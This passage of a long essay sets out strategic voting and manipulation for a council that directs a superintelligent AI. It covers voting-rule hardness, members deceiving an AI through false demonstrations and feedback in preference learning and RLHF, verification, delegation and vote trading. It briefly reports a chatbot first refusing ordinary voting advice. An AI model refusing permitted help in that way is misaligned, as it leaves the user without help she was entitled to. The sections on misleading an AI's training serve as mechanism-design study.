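If all the members have forecasts, each forecast must account for how the other members will react to their own forecasts. Strategic voting then usually has many equilibria, meaning combinations of ballots in which no member would want to change only their own ballot. For example, when the order with the most first places wins, almost any two orders can become the front-runners just because everyone expects them to. A better forecast of the members' preferences doesn't settle which two it will be.

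### Too hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a manipulable rule might still be safe in practice if finding a successful misreport took too much computation.

They also showed that the computation is easy for many rules, including the Borda count. Their method ranks the manipulator's preferred winner first, then fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. Member 3 starts by putting Y first, which gives it seven points. X already has six from the other two members, so second place would take it to eight. Z can safely go second. Third place would bring X level with Y, so W goes third and X last. The resulting ballot, Y, Z, W, X, is the same one that made Y win.

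Other rules are much harder to manipulate in theory. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful misreport under instant-runoff voting is *NP-hard*. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

That result depends on letting the number of options grow. With four orders there are only 24 possible rankings, so a member can try them all. Three members working together have 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 combinations, which an ordinary laptop can check easily. Even with ten orders, a single manipulator has only about 3.6 million rankings to try.

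Longer lists of options are not much safer, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which a manipulator may never meet. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method for manipulating instant-runoff voting whose running time is at most proportional to the number of voters times 1.62 raised to the number of options. For 20 options, that power is about 15,000, whereas trying every possible ranking would mean checking more than two billion billion. In experiments, Walsh found that the method could often work quickly with hundreds of options.

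Weighted votes can make strategic voting computationally hard even when there are only three possible orders. Suppose each member vetoes one order, and the order with the least weight of vetoes wins. A bloc that wants X may have to divide its vetoes almost equally by weight between Y and Z, and splitting a list of numbers into two equal sums is a classic hard problem. But if all nine founders of MacAskill's proposed project formed such a bloc, they would have only 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide their vetoes. Computational hardness therefore doesn't protect a small council from strategic voting, with or without a superintelligence.

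### Language models as voters and advisers

Researchers have started to test whether current AI systems can vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 small elections with five voters, three to five options and five voting rules. The model receives its assigned preferences and all the other ballots, then submits its own. A program checks every ballot the model could submit to determine whether a profitable misreport exists and how good the best one is. Half the elections allow a profitable misreport. Some versions of the instructions ask for the best possible result, while others remind the model that honesty matters.

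The paper gives baselines for the test but no results for language models. A ballot chosen at random improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible. The figure is 30% for instant-runoff voting and 13% for Borda. Successful misreports are therefore fairly common when an instant-runoff election is manipulable. This suggests that the networks in the experiments by Holliday and colleagues struggled with that rule because they lacked information about the other ballots.

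Chatbots already give people advice on strategic voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round of the mayoral election. Anthropic's chatbot Claude at first declined to tell her how to vote. After she asked for strategic options, it told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt was eliminated, and Bass and Raman both reached the final round.

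The civil liberties organisation Liberties found that the chatbots it examined gave almost no attention to strategic voting when they advised voters. They may still help users who ask about it, which on a council would give an advantage to the members who think to ask.

### Is strategic voting wrong?

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in 2008 that democrats should not worry about manipulation. They rejected the complaints that manipulation is insincere and that it makes voting less transparent.

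Their view is easiest to accept for compromising. The seventh member, who voted for Q, truly preferred Q to P, and no other order had a chance of winning. If everyone knows the rule, a ballot is closer to a move in a game than to sworn testimony. Burying is harder to defend on these grounds, because member 3 ranked X below two orders they considered worse.

Conitzer and Walsh reply to the defence by listing harms that strategic voting causes even if it isn't dishonest. Less sophisticated voters lose influence, and everyone wastes effort on tactics. Equal access to a superintelligent adviser would reduce both problems, since every member would get excellent tactical advice with little effort.

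Better advice helps less with another harm on their list, which is that a widely liked option can lose because nobody expects it to win. Suppose the three supporters of P and the three supporters of Q all rank R second. R would beat either rival 4–3 in a head-to-head vote. But if the seventh member, who ranks R first, votes for Q, R gets no votes, and the council may never learn that R was the Condorcet winner.

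The loss of information is especially serious for a council that commands an AI, because an order can't specify everything and the AI may consult the ballots to fill in the details. Suppose members 1 and 2 both bury Y, and X narrowly wins. An AI that believed their ballots would carry out X in a way that avoided anything resembling Y, even though Y is really both members' second choice.

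## Misleading an AI that infers what the members want

If ballots can mislead the AI, the council might do without them. The AI would infer what each member wants from how they work, spend and talk, then choose the order with the highest weighted total of the members' utilities, the kind of sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports.

With the earlier utilities and equal weights, space settlement (Y) wins with 1.9 points, against 1.5 each for medicine (X) and the reserve (Z). C values settlement at 0, medicine at 0.5 and the reserve at 1. Suppose C acts for a few months as though medicine were nearly as good as the reserve, and the AI concludes that C values medicine at 0.95. Medicine then wins by 1.95 to 1.9, and C avoids its worst outcome without voting.

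The others can do the same. Medicine is B's last choice, so B acts as though the reserve were worth 0.98 instead of 0.5, which raises the reserve to 1.98. The reserve is A's last choice, so A pretends to like settlement as much as medicine, which raises settlement to 2.0. The council is back where it started, but the AI is now wrong about what all three members want.

Someone who has an AI to themselves has no reason to deceive it about their goals, because it is trying to achieve them. An AI that serves several people pursues their total benefit, while each of them cares about their own share, so each may have a reason to deceive it.

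### The best misleading demonstration

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, an AI helps a person whose goals it must infer from the person's actions. The multi-principal version has several people with different goals. Demonstrating a goal to the AI is a way of sending it a message, so Gibbard's theorem on manipulation applies to demonstrations as it does to ballots.

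In one common method, each person demonstrates how they would do a task, and the AI looks for the single goal that best explains all the demonstrations together. Its behaviour then matches their average. Suppose A wants half of the capacity to go to medicine, while B and C demonstrate shares of 20% and 30%. If A honestly demonstrates 50%, medicine gets the average, 33%. To get 50%, A should demonstrate

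3 × 50 − 20 − 30 = 100%.

Real tasks have many features, and people are limited in what they can demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues show that under these conditions, finding the best misleading demonstration is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Their program solved it almost instantly on a small grid with two demonstrators, one honest and one strategic. Computational difficulty therefore protects this kind of learning from manipulation no better than it protects a small council's ballots.

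### Demonstrations with real consequences

Their remedy is to learn from work that matters to the person doing it. If C has to run an actual hospital or an actual reserve fund, pretending has a price. Each member then wants to maximise

β × (value of their own work) + (value of what the AI does afterwards),

where β measures how much the member cares about the direct results of the demonstration relative to the AI's later action.

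Suppose the member and the AI each take one action, worth a whole number between 0 and *M* to that member. Any demonstration other than the member's true favourite loses at least 1 point of direct value, which reduces the member's payoff by at least β. The AI's action can add at most *M*. If β is greater than *M*, honesty is best whatever the others do and however the AI combines the demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues state the bound in terms of the reward at each step, but gains can add up over a long task, so *M* has to cover the total value of all the AI's actions.

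When values need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and their next best. A values medicine at 1 and settlement at 0.9, so γ is 0.1 and *M* is 1. So A's own work would have to matter to A more than ten times as much as what the AI does.

Smaller stakes still help. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, a lottery breaks ties, and each person's utilities add up to 1. A voter's best ballot depends on the others only if they split between the voter's second and third choices. Voting for the favourite then produces a three-way tie, worth one-third on average. Voting for the second choice makes it win outright, which is better if it is worth more than one-third, as it is for exactly one-third of all possible utilities.

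If β is 1, the voter also receives the direct value of whichever option they vote for. Switching now benefits the voter only if twice the value of the second choice exceeds the value of the first plus one-third, and the manipulable share falls to one-ninth. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β. These are shares of one voter's possible utilities, so they aren't comparable with the earlier counts of manipulable profiles.

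The formula also shows why the remedy works poorly for a superintelligence. The more the AI can do, the less a member's own work matters by comparison, and the smaller β becomes. For example, a member would run a hospital badly for a year to influence what happens to other galaxies. At β = 0.01, the manipulable share is 32.7%, barely lower than with no consequences at all.

Members' behavior before they knew about the council is better evidence of what they want, because they had no reason to fake it. But it may be out of date, and few people have ever had to choose between medicine and settling space.

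Even honest demonstrations leave out information that the AI needs to maximise the total. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also describe a procedure in which the AI rewards people only for actions they have not chosen before, so that they reveal their second and third choices. With *m* actions, the best possible total can still exceed the procedure's average total by a factor that grows roughly as √(*m* log *m*).

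### Training from human feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the people who compare a language model's answers during training try to influence the result. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the training method estimates everyone's weights and maximises average utility.

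Their simplest example, adapted to the council, has two plans. Plan P provides half a unit of medicine and half a unit of settlement. Plan Q provides three-quarters of a unit of medicine and no settlement. A cares only about medicine and B only about settlement.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
| Value to B | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 | P |
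| Total if A pretends to dislike settlement | 0.5 | 0.75 | Q |

A has no objection to settlement, but pretending to have one raises A's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B with nothing. A member can use much the same tactic to manipulate a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person.

One liar can also do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which someone claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody values, because the option that has it also contains a tiny amount of what they want. The AI then gives up almost everything the others value. This works only if one person can claim to care as much as all the others combined, so putting every member on a scale from 0 to 1 would limit the damage but not prevent it, as C's deception showed.

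A fully strategyproof method can miss a good compromise. Suppose each of ten members has a different favourite, and all ten have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Summed over the members, the second choice is worth nearly 10 and each favourite about 1. Gibbard's theorem for rules that use chance implies that a strategyproof method can only mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed options, so it will almost never find the compromise if there are many options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy when *k* people take part.

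### Taking the median

To do better, they restrict the problem and replace the average with a median. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would also be consistent with those comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median of the members' weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

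Suppose the three members' weights on settlement are −1, 0.2 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the AI favours settlement. If the first member claims a weight of −100, the average falls sharply but the median is still 0.2. That member can move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would raise it when the member wants it lower.

This method is strategyproof when the reported weights are known exactly. When they are estimated, it is only approximately strategyproof, because errors can shift the median and give someone a small reason to lie. The upper bound on the gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every policy that a liar might bring about, not just the good ones.

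The restriction is serious for a council. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the AI can set each feature independently of the others, but A, B and C are arguing about one stock of capacity, so more medicine means less settlement. The proof does not apply when features compete in this way.

The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If two of five members would suffer badly from an order and the other three would slightly enjoy it, the median matches the preference of the three. The method's results approach the highest average utility as the group grows, provided that the median and average weights converge. A council of three or ten is too small to rely on that convergence.

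### Impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategyproof. They too assume that utilities are weighted sums of features. Their AI makes a long series of choices between two options, and its training affects how likely it is to pick each one.

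A model's parameters affect people's welfare in a complicated way, so the model is described by its *impact* instead. Each decision contributes the difference in features between the first option and the second, multiplied by (p − 1/2), where p is the probability that the AI picks the first. The impact is the average of these products over all the decisions. It measures how much more or less of each feature the AI delivers than a coin toss would.

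Suppose the AI faces two equally common decisions. In one, the first option provides 4 more units of medicine than the second, and in the other, it provides 4 more units of settlement. An AI that always takes the first option in the medicine decision and tosses a coin in the other has an impact of 1 on medicine (½ × 4 × ½) and 0 on settlement. The possible impacts fill a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. With more decisions, the shape has more sides, but it never has dents or holes.

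A member's welfare is the sum of the impacts on each feature, each multiplied by the member's weight on that feature. Maximising a weighted total of everyone's welfare therefore means moving as far as possible across the shape in one direction, to a corner or an edge. The main theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues also shows that for every impact inside the shape, some setting of the model's parameters produces it, and all settings that produce it lead to the same decisions. Designers can therefore choose the impact first and then find a model that produces it.

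### Menus

In this framework, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each member the best item on a menu that the member's own report can't change. The menu may depend on what everyone else reports. Because a member can't change the menu, an honest report gets them the item they like best on it. Conversely, the outcomes a member could bring about by varying their report always form such a menu, and if the rule is strategyproof, an honest report must get them the best of those outcomes.

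The weighted sum that opened this section fails the test. If A and B are honest and everyone's values are limited to a scale from 0 to 1, C can bring about either medicine or settlement, but not the reserve. If C is also honest, the result is settlement, which C values less than medicine.

Finding menus that fit together is much harder, because a single outcome has to be every member's favourite from their own menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues call an explicit description of all strategyproof rules a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a short list of options. It still appears to be open in late 2026, but an important part has been solved. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a new proof of Aanund Hylland's theorem that, among rules that use reported utilities and respect unanimous wishes in a weak sense, only random dictatorship is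 strategyproof. The remaining problem is to describe the strategyproof rules that sometimes ignore unanimity.

Another approach is to require only that members with certain kinds of preferences can't gain by misreporting, as Lederer (2025) does in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. Consider a rule for three options that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks an option at random. Members can't gain by misreporting if they value their second choice exactly halfway between their first and last, as B and C do. But A's second choice, settlement, is worth 0.9 to A. When all three are honest, their preferences form a cycle, and the resulting lottery is worth 0.63 to A on average. A does better by ranking settlement first, which makes it the Condorcet winner. With four or more options, Lederer proves that no rule that always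 picks the Condorcet winner when there is one can stop members from gaining by misreporting, even if their preferences are restricted to a very narrow set, as long as that set treats the options alike.

### Deciding each question separately

Hylland's theorem allows members to have any utilities over the options. In impact space, utilities must be weighted sums of features, so more rules can be strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a large family of them, called *voting by issues*. Under these rules, each decision is between two options and depends only on which one each member prefers. The rule either picks an option or sets the probability of picking it. Gaining votes never makes an option less likely to be picked, and an option that every member prefers is always picked.

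Exaggeration is useless here because the rule uses only the direction of each preference. A member's welfare is also a sum over the separate decisions, so a member can't gain by voting dishonestly in one of them for the sake of another.

This works for an AI that makes thousands of small choices between pairs of options. But if A, B and C decided between each pair of their three orders by majority vote, they would be back in their original cycle.

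A random dictatorship belongs to the same family. For each decision, the AI does what a randomly chosen member would want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed model can reproduce the average effects of this lottery, exactly or as closely as anyone likes, through the randomness in its own answers, so nobody needs to train a model for each member and draw lots between them. But average effects offer little reassurance when a single order can't be undone, because C would still face a one-in-three chance that B's wish to settle space prevails.

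If developers pool everyone's comparisons, and the training questions resemble the ones the AI will later face, ordinary training from human feedback produces an AI with the same average effects as one that picks a random person for each question and copies an answer from them. People who care only a little tend to answer inconsistently, so a member can gain influence by choosing the same side every time. In theory, exaggerating more always helps a little more. If everyone is perfectly consistent, nobody can exaggerate any further, and the result is a strategyproof random dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result because the method they studied adds up estimated weights.

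### What random dictatorship costs

Suppose one member gains 10 from an order and the other two lose 1 each. Issuing it would add 8 to total welfare, but a random dictatorship would issue it only a third of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case a random dictatorship loses almost all of the possible welfare. They also estimated people's utilities from four sets of real choices and compared a random dictatorship with the rule that maximises total welfare. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over coin-tossing the random dictatorship lost, and the average gap between the majority and minority shares.

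| Choices | Gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41 points | 41.8% |

A council loses more by using the rule when its members disagree more, which is a problem because disagreement is why it needs a rule. The last figure is also the least certain, because the fitted utilities predicted only 60% of the choices held back for testing. The four tests measure how much a council would give up for honesty, but none involved strategic behaviour, so they don't show how much members would lie without the rule.

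Some people in the chatbot data ended up worse off than under coin-tossing, whether the AI maximised total welfare, learned from pooled feedback or followed a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone and maximising the total subject to that floor. In effect, the AI gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. This is humane if the AI knows what people want, but it also lets members gain influence by seeming to be badly hurt.

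### When the AI can check

So far the AI has had to believe what it sees. In 1986 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont analysed *partial verification*, in which people can get away with some lies but not others. For example, the AI might detect any claim that is more than 0.2 from the truth. C could then get away with claiming to value medicine at 0.7, but the deception would fail because C would have to claim more than 0.9 for it to work.

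Suppose the AI checks claims this way, and the council wants medicine to win if C values it at 0.5 or more, but C would always prefer medicine to win. If the AI sets the bar at a claim of 0.5, a C who values medicine at 0.4 can safely exaggerate enough to reach it. If it sets the bar at 0.7, a C at 0.5 can just reach it by exaggerating, while a C at 0.4 can't. The higher bar does what the council wants, but only because C lies. The revelation principle normally lets a designer replace a rule that involves lying with an honest one, but Green and Laffont showed that it can fail under partial verification.

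*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) assumes that checks reveal the truth but are expensive. A decision-maker must choose whether to adopt a new policy, and each participant knows how much good or harm it would do from their own point of view. Participants can cast a plain vote, which has a standard weight, or claim a specific amount of good or harm, which counts at its stated size minus the cost of checking it. The policy passes if the total is positive. The decision-maker checks a claim only when it is *decisive*, meaning that a plain vote from that participant would have changed the result. Anyone caught lying gets the opposite of what they wanted.

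A member who is already getting their way has no reason to lie. A member who isn't can change the result only by making a big enough claim, and the decision-maker always checks such claims. So each member does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever the others' circumstances. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that no other rule does better for the decision-maker on average, after subtracting the cost of checking.

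However, the check on one member's claim depends on the others being honest. Suppose checks use no resources, a plain vote counts as 1 for or against, and three members' true values are −5, 2 and 2. The total is −1, so the policy fails. If the second member claims 6, the total becomes 3. That claim is decisive, because a plain vote would have made the total −2, so the check exposes the lie. But if the second and third members both claim 6, the total is 7, and replacing either claim with a plain vote still leaves 2. Neither claim is decisive, so nobody checks them and the policy passes. Two friends on a small council could easily arrange this.

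If checking were easy enough, the AI could check every member's claims, though members might object to having their private lives searched before every vote. Checking only the claims that decide the outcome would spare most members this search, but it would let friends coordinate their lies.

### Imperfect lie detectors

Erlanson and Kleiner also consider a check that exposes a lie with probability *p* and otherwise finds nothing wrong. A strong claim must then not raise a supporter's chance of getting their way above 1/(1 − *p*) times the least influential supporter's chance. If the check catches half of all lies, the limit is twice that chance.

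Checking only decisive claims also stops working, because people then lose nothing by lying. A false claim either makes no difference, gets caught and leaves the liar no worse off than honesty would have, or goes undetected. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes check people whose claims were not decisive.

People are poor at detecting lies. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing. Software can do somewhat better: in a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained on true and false statements about weekend plans correctly classified about 67% of new ones. Such a detector also labels some true statements as lies, which Erlanson and Kleiner's imperfect check never does. A council that relied on the detector would sometimes punish a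 member for a true claim when the claim mattered most.

A superintelligence would presumably do far better, but it would find some claims easier to check than others. It can examine the engineering behind B's claim that settlement could support a trillion lives, but the evidence for whether B cares deeply about those lives, as B claims, is inside B's head.

### When nobody can lie

Finally, suppose the AI can read everyone's preferences perfectly and without effort. C can no longer pretend to value medicine at 0.95, but C can resign and hand the seat to a deputy who really values it at 0.95, with settlement at 0 and the reserve at 1. The AI reads the deputy's mind correctly, medicine wins 1.95 to 1.9, and C gets the same benefit as before without anyone lying.

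Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Bård Harstad analysed it in 2010 for groups that vote on joint projects and can compensate reluctant participants. A delegate who dislikes the project can demand more compensation, while one who likes it is more likely to be part of the winning majority. The larger the majority required, the more a member gains by sending a reluctant delegate, because the others can't easily reach that majority without the delegate's vote.

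The AI could ignore deputies and read C's own mind. This is a good solution when the members are individuals acting for themselves. But in MacAskill's proposed project the members are governments, which have no single mind to read. If the AI consults their representatives, each government has a reason to appoint someone whose extreme preferences would help it. Consulting their citizens instead would make the council a very different institution.

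C could also keep the seat and change their own preferences. Months of visiting hospitals and reading about disease might raise the value C places on medicine from 0.5 to 0.95, and a superintelligent adviser could probably recommend a faster method. This is worth doing by C's original standards, because it replaces an order worth 0 with one worth 0.5. The AI then infers C's new preferences accurately and acts on them.

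The incentive is worse if the AI measures how much each member would suffer from losing, instead of putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. Members can then influence it most by becoming people who would find defeat unbearable. Politicians already do a mild version of this when they stake their reputations on a policy, which makes losing hurt them more.

An AI that could read minds could probably tell why a member had changed, and the council could order it to ignore changes made to influence the result. But people rarely change for only one reason, and C might have visited the hospitals anyway. A simpler rule would use everyone's preferences from some date before the council began. Members would then gain nothing by changing themselves, but the AI would also have to ignore everything they had learned since, including whatever it had taught them.

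## Vote trading: how pairs of members can gain and the whole council lose

When a council takes a majority vote on a single yes-or-no order, no member acting alone can gain by misreporting their preference. If it votes on several such orders, two members can gain by misreporting together.

Suppose A, B and C are considering three new orders, P, Q and R. Each has the AI build something that one member badly wants, using capacity that the other two would rather keep. The members' values lie on a common scale, where issuing no order is worth 0:

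| Member | Order P | Order Q | Order R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −3 | −3 |
| B | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −3 | +5 |

If the members vote sincerely on one order at a time, each order fails by 2–1. But A can offer to vote for Q if B votes for P. Both orders then pass by 2–1, and A and B each gain 5 − 3 = 2 points. C loses 6 points. Together, the three members are 2 points worse off than if the council had done nothing.

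This exchange of support is *vote trading*, or *logrolling*. A's vote for Q is a misreport, because A would rather see Q fail. In a compromise, by contrast, the members rewrite an order until more of them really prefer it to having no order. In bribery, a member votes a certain way in return for money or some other private benefit. *International Vote Buying* (2013) describes states offering one another material benefits for votes in international institutions as legal and fairly routine, although the same conduct would be a crime in a domestic election. A package deal that every member accepts also differs from vote trading, because nobody outside the deal bears a loss. The trade between A and B leaves C worse off, and C never agreed to it.

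### When every pair makes a deal

Suppose B and C privately make the same kind of deal over Q and R, and A and C make one over P and R. Each pair expects its deal to gain each member 2 points, because it judges the deal as though it were the only one. All three orders pass, and every member ends up with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. William Riker and Steven Brams named this the *paradox of vote trading* in 1973. Each trade benefits the people who make it, but everyone would be better off if nobody had traded.

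Secrecy is partly to blame here. If B and C could only trade after A and B had openly done so, B would refuse to trade with C, since Q would already be passing and B would lose 3 points from R. But openness isn't enough to prevent the paradox. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory and experiments, describes Riker and Brams's original example, in which three members trade openly over six proposals. Without trading, all six would pass and each member would get 2 points. Each pair can trade votes to defeat two of the proposals. In each trade, as in the deal between A and B, the partners gain 2 points each and the third member loses 6.

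| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member gains from two trades and loses from one, so each ends up 2 points worse off. A member who refused to trade would do even worse, because they would give up both gains and still lose 6 points when the other two traded.

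A chair can produce the same result without anyone making a promise. Casella and Macé describe work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia on how a chair can cut proposals into pieces and recombine them. Suppose half of an order has half of its effect, and the chair puts half of P and half of Q into one bill. The bill gives A and B 1 point each and takes 3 from C, so it passes. A second bill combines the other half of P with half of R, and a third combines the remaining halves of Q and R. Each passes by 2–1, and together they enact all three orders, which leaves every member at −1. Members who foresee this still have reason to vote the same way, because A, for example, gains a point from each bill that contains half of P, whatever happens to the other bills.

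### The cycle beneath the trade

A majority cycle lies behind the trade between A and B:

| Winning package | Losing package | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | No orders | A and B |
| P alone | P and Q | A and C |
| No orders | P alone | B and C |

C can use this cycle to break up the deal. C offers to vote for P and asks only that A vote against Q. A's payoff rises from 2 to 5, and C's loss shrinks from 6 to 3, even though C has helped pass an order that C dislikes. Casella and Macé report a model by Rafael Hortala-Vallve in which a legislator also gives away support, apparently for nothing, to prevent a worse combination. After A breaks the deal, B will gladly join C in voting down P, which returns the council to where it began.

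Peter Bernholz proved in 1973 that vote trading of this kind always implies a majority cycle when there are two issues, and Thomas Schwartz and others worked on more general versions. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof for any number of issues. It assumes an odd number of members, simple majority rule, no member who is indifferent between two packages, and *separable preferences*, meaning that a member's view of one order does not depend on which other orders the council issues.

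If members vote sincerely on each order, the council chooses the sincere package, which in the example is no orders at all. Every other package goes against the majority on at least one order, so a majority prefers the package that reverses only that decision. If a coalition with a majority of the votes prefers some traded package to the sincere one, then the sincere package loses too. In that case every package loses to another, and because the number of packages is finite, the majority preferences must form a cycle.

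Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and argued that the conditions for vote trading and for cyclical majorities are logically equivalent. Miller makes a narrower claim about what a cycle implies. A cycle does not guarantee that some majority could gain by trading unless every package loses to another. If the packages in the cycle all lose to the one that sincere voting produces, the cycle gives no majority a reason to depart from it.

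The result contradicts the economist Gordon Tullock, who thought that cycles would vanish if vote trading were normal. Miller concludes that considering issues together can create cycles even when each issue separately has a clear majority. The result assumes separable preferences, which limits how far it applies to a council that commands a superintelligence. If Q is worthless unless the AI has first built P, nobody can say whether a majority favours Q without knowing whether the AI will build P.

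### When trading adds to the total

Now suppose each order gives its supporter 8 points instead of 5, and each of the other members still loses 3. If A and B trade votes, they each gain 5 points and C loses 6, so the total rises by 4. If all three orders pass, every member gains 2. If members voted sincerely, all three orders would fail, because two members mildly oppose each order and each of their votes counts as much as that of the member who badly wants it.

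Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make their main argument for vote trading in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that trading lets a minority give up votes on questions that matter less to it in exchange for votes on questions it feels strongly about. They add that trading changes the outcome only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

One of their examples is a law that would deny Southern Democrats access to free radio time. They suggest it might pass in a national referendum but would have no chance in Congress, because its targets would promise support on other bills to anyone who voted against it. A council member whose colleagues were casually considering restricting their access to the AI could use the same defence. The defence would be weaker if the restriction also removed the member's vote, since the member would then have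 nothing to offer in later bargains.

The numbers show when private gain and total gain come apart. In a council of *n* members, with *n* odd, suppose each member has a favourite order that is worth *g* to them and costs everyone else *l*. If a bare majority agrees to pass all of its members' orders, each of them gains when

*g* > *l* × (*n* − 1)/2,

but the council's total rises only when *g* is more than twice that threshold. In a council of eleven where each order costs every other member 1 point, six members can profit from orders worth more than 5 points each to their supporters. Those orders add to the total only if they are worth more than 10. For A, B and C, the harmful range runs from 3 to 6, and 5 falls inside it.

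Buchanan and Tullock also saw this danger, in an imagined township where a hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads and approve each repair by majority vote. If the farmers voted sincerely on one road at a time, they would repair none, since only four or five of them use any given road. If they trade votes, each farmer bargains with enough others to get their own road repaired, and weighs the cost of the roads covered by those bargains. But each farmer also pays for roads repaired under other farmers' bargains, so the township ends up spending more on its roads than the farmers living along them would think worthwhile.

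### What happens when trades are binding

A promise to vote for something is easy to break, so theorists often assume that vote trades are binding. In Casella and Palfrey's model (*Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, 2018), members hold a separate paper ballot for each proposal and can hand these ballots to one another. They trade whenever a trade would immediately give everyone taking part a better result.

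Casella and Palfrey prove that some finite sequence of trades always leads to a *stable* distribution of ballots, from which no permitted group would want to trade again. If groups of any size may trade, the result is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other result is better for some members and worse for none. If only pairs may trade, and they exchange only ballots that change a result, trading always stops eventually. Each trade gives both partners ballots on proposals they care more about in return for ballots on proposals they care less about, which can't go on forever. But trading may stop at the bottom row of the Riker and Brams example, where everyone has lost.

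With P, Q and R, trading stops after one deal. Once B votes with A on P and A votes with B on Q, C can't offer a trade that would undo either result without the consent of the member who would lose by it. The outcome is stable and Pareto optimal, because any change that helped C would hurt A or B. But C still loses 6 points and the council as a whole loses 2, so Pareto optimality is a weak assurance for a member left out of the deal.

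Binding trades can also lead a council away from a Condorcet winner. Casella and Palfrey prove that trading is sure to reach the Condorcet winner, if one exists, when the council has only three members or only two proposals, but not in general. In a larger council, two pivotal members can change the results even if most of their colleagues dislike the new package, so trading can occur without the kind of cycle in Miller's proof.

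Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested vote trading between pairs with 85 students, who traded in groups of five over two or three proposals. Everyone could see how much each proposal mattered to everyone else. They had about three minutes to exchange ballots one for one, with extra time after each trade, and a computer then cast every ballot the way its holder preferred. In one set-up with three proposals, sincere voting without trades would pass only one, and that outcome was the Condorcet winner. The theory predicted that trading would lead the group to pass all three, which would cut its combined earnings from 153 points to 125.

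The final distributions of ballots were stable in 76% of rounds with two proposals and 64% of rounds with three. On average, participants gained and lost ballots where the theory predicted they would. The individual trades fitted the theory less well. Many gave people more ballots on the proposals they cared about without changing any result. These people may have been guarding against later trades.

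Greater foresight would not necessarily help. Casella and Macé report that, in theory, members who judge each trade by where the whole chain of trades will end may be unable to reach a stable distribution of votes. Such a chain can also never end at the Condorcet winner, because sincere voting would already have produced that result and nobody would start trading to get it. Members with a superintelligent adviser might come much closer to this kind of foresight than the students did.

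In their review, Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading and markets for votes are typically inefficient, and that trading reliably yields higher welfare than ordinary voting only under restrictive assumptions. They are more hopeful about systems that let members move their own votes from one decision to another without a trading partner.

### Evidence from legislatures, international bodies and blockchains

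Legislators rarely admit to trading votes, so researchers have to infer it from voting records. In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) examined about 2.5 million individual votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2015. They treated two members as connected if they graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. They compared votes by the same legislator on the same bill, so a shared liking for the bill couldn't explain the results.

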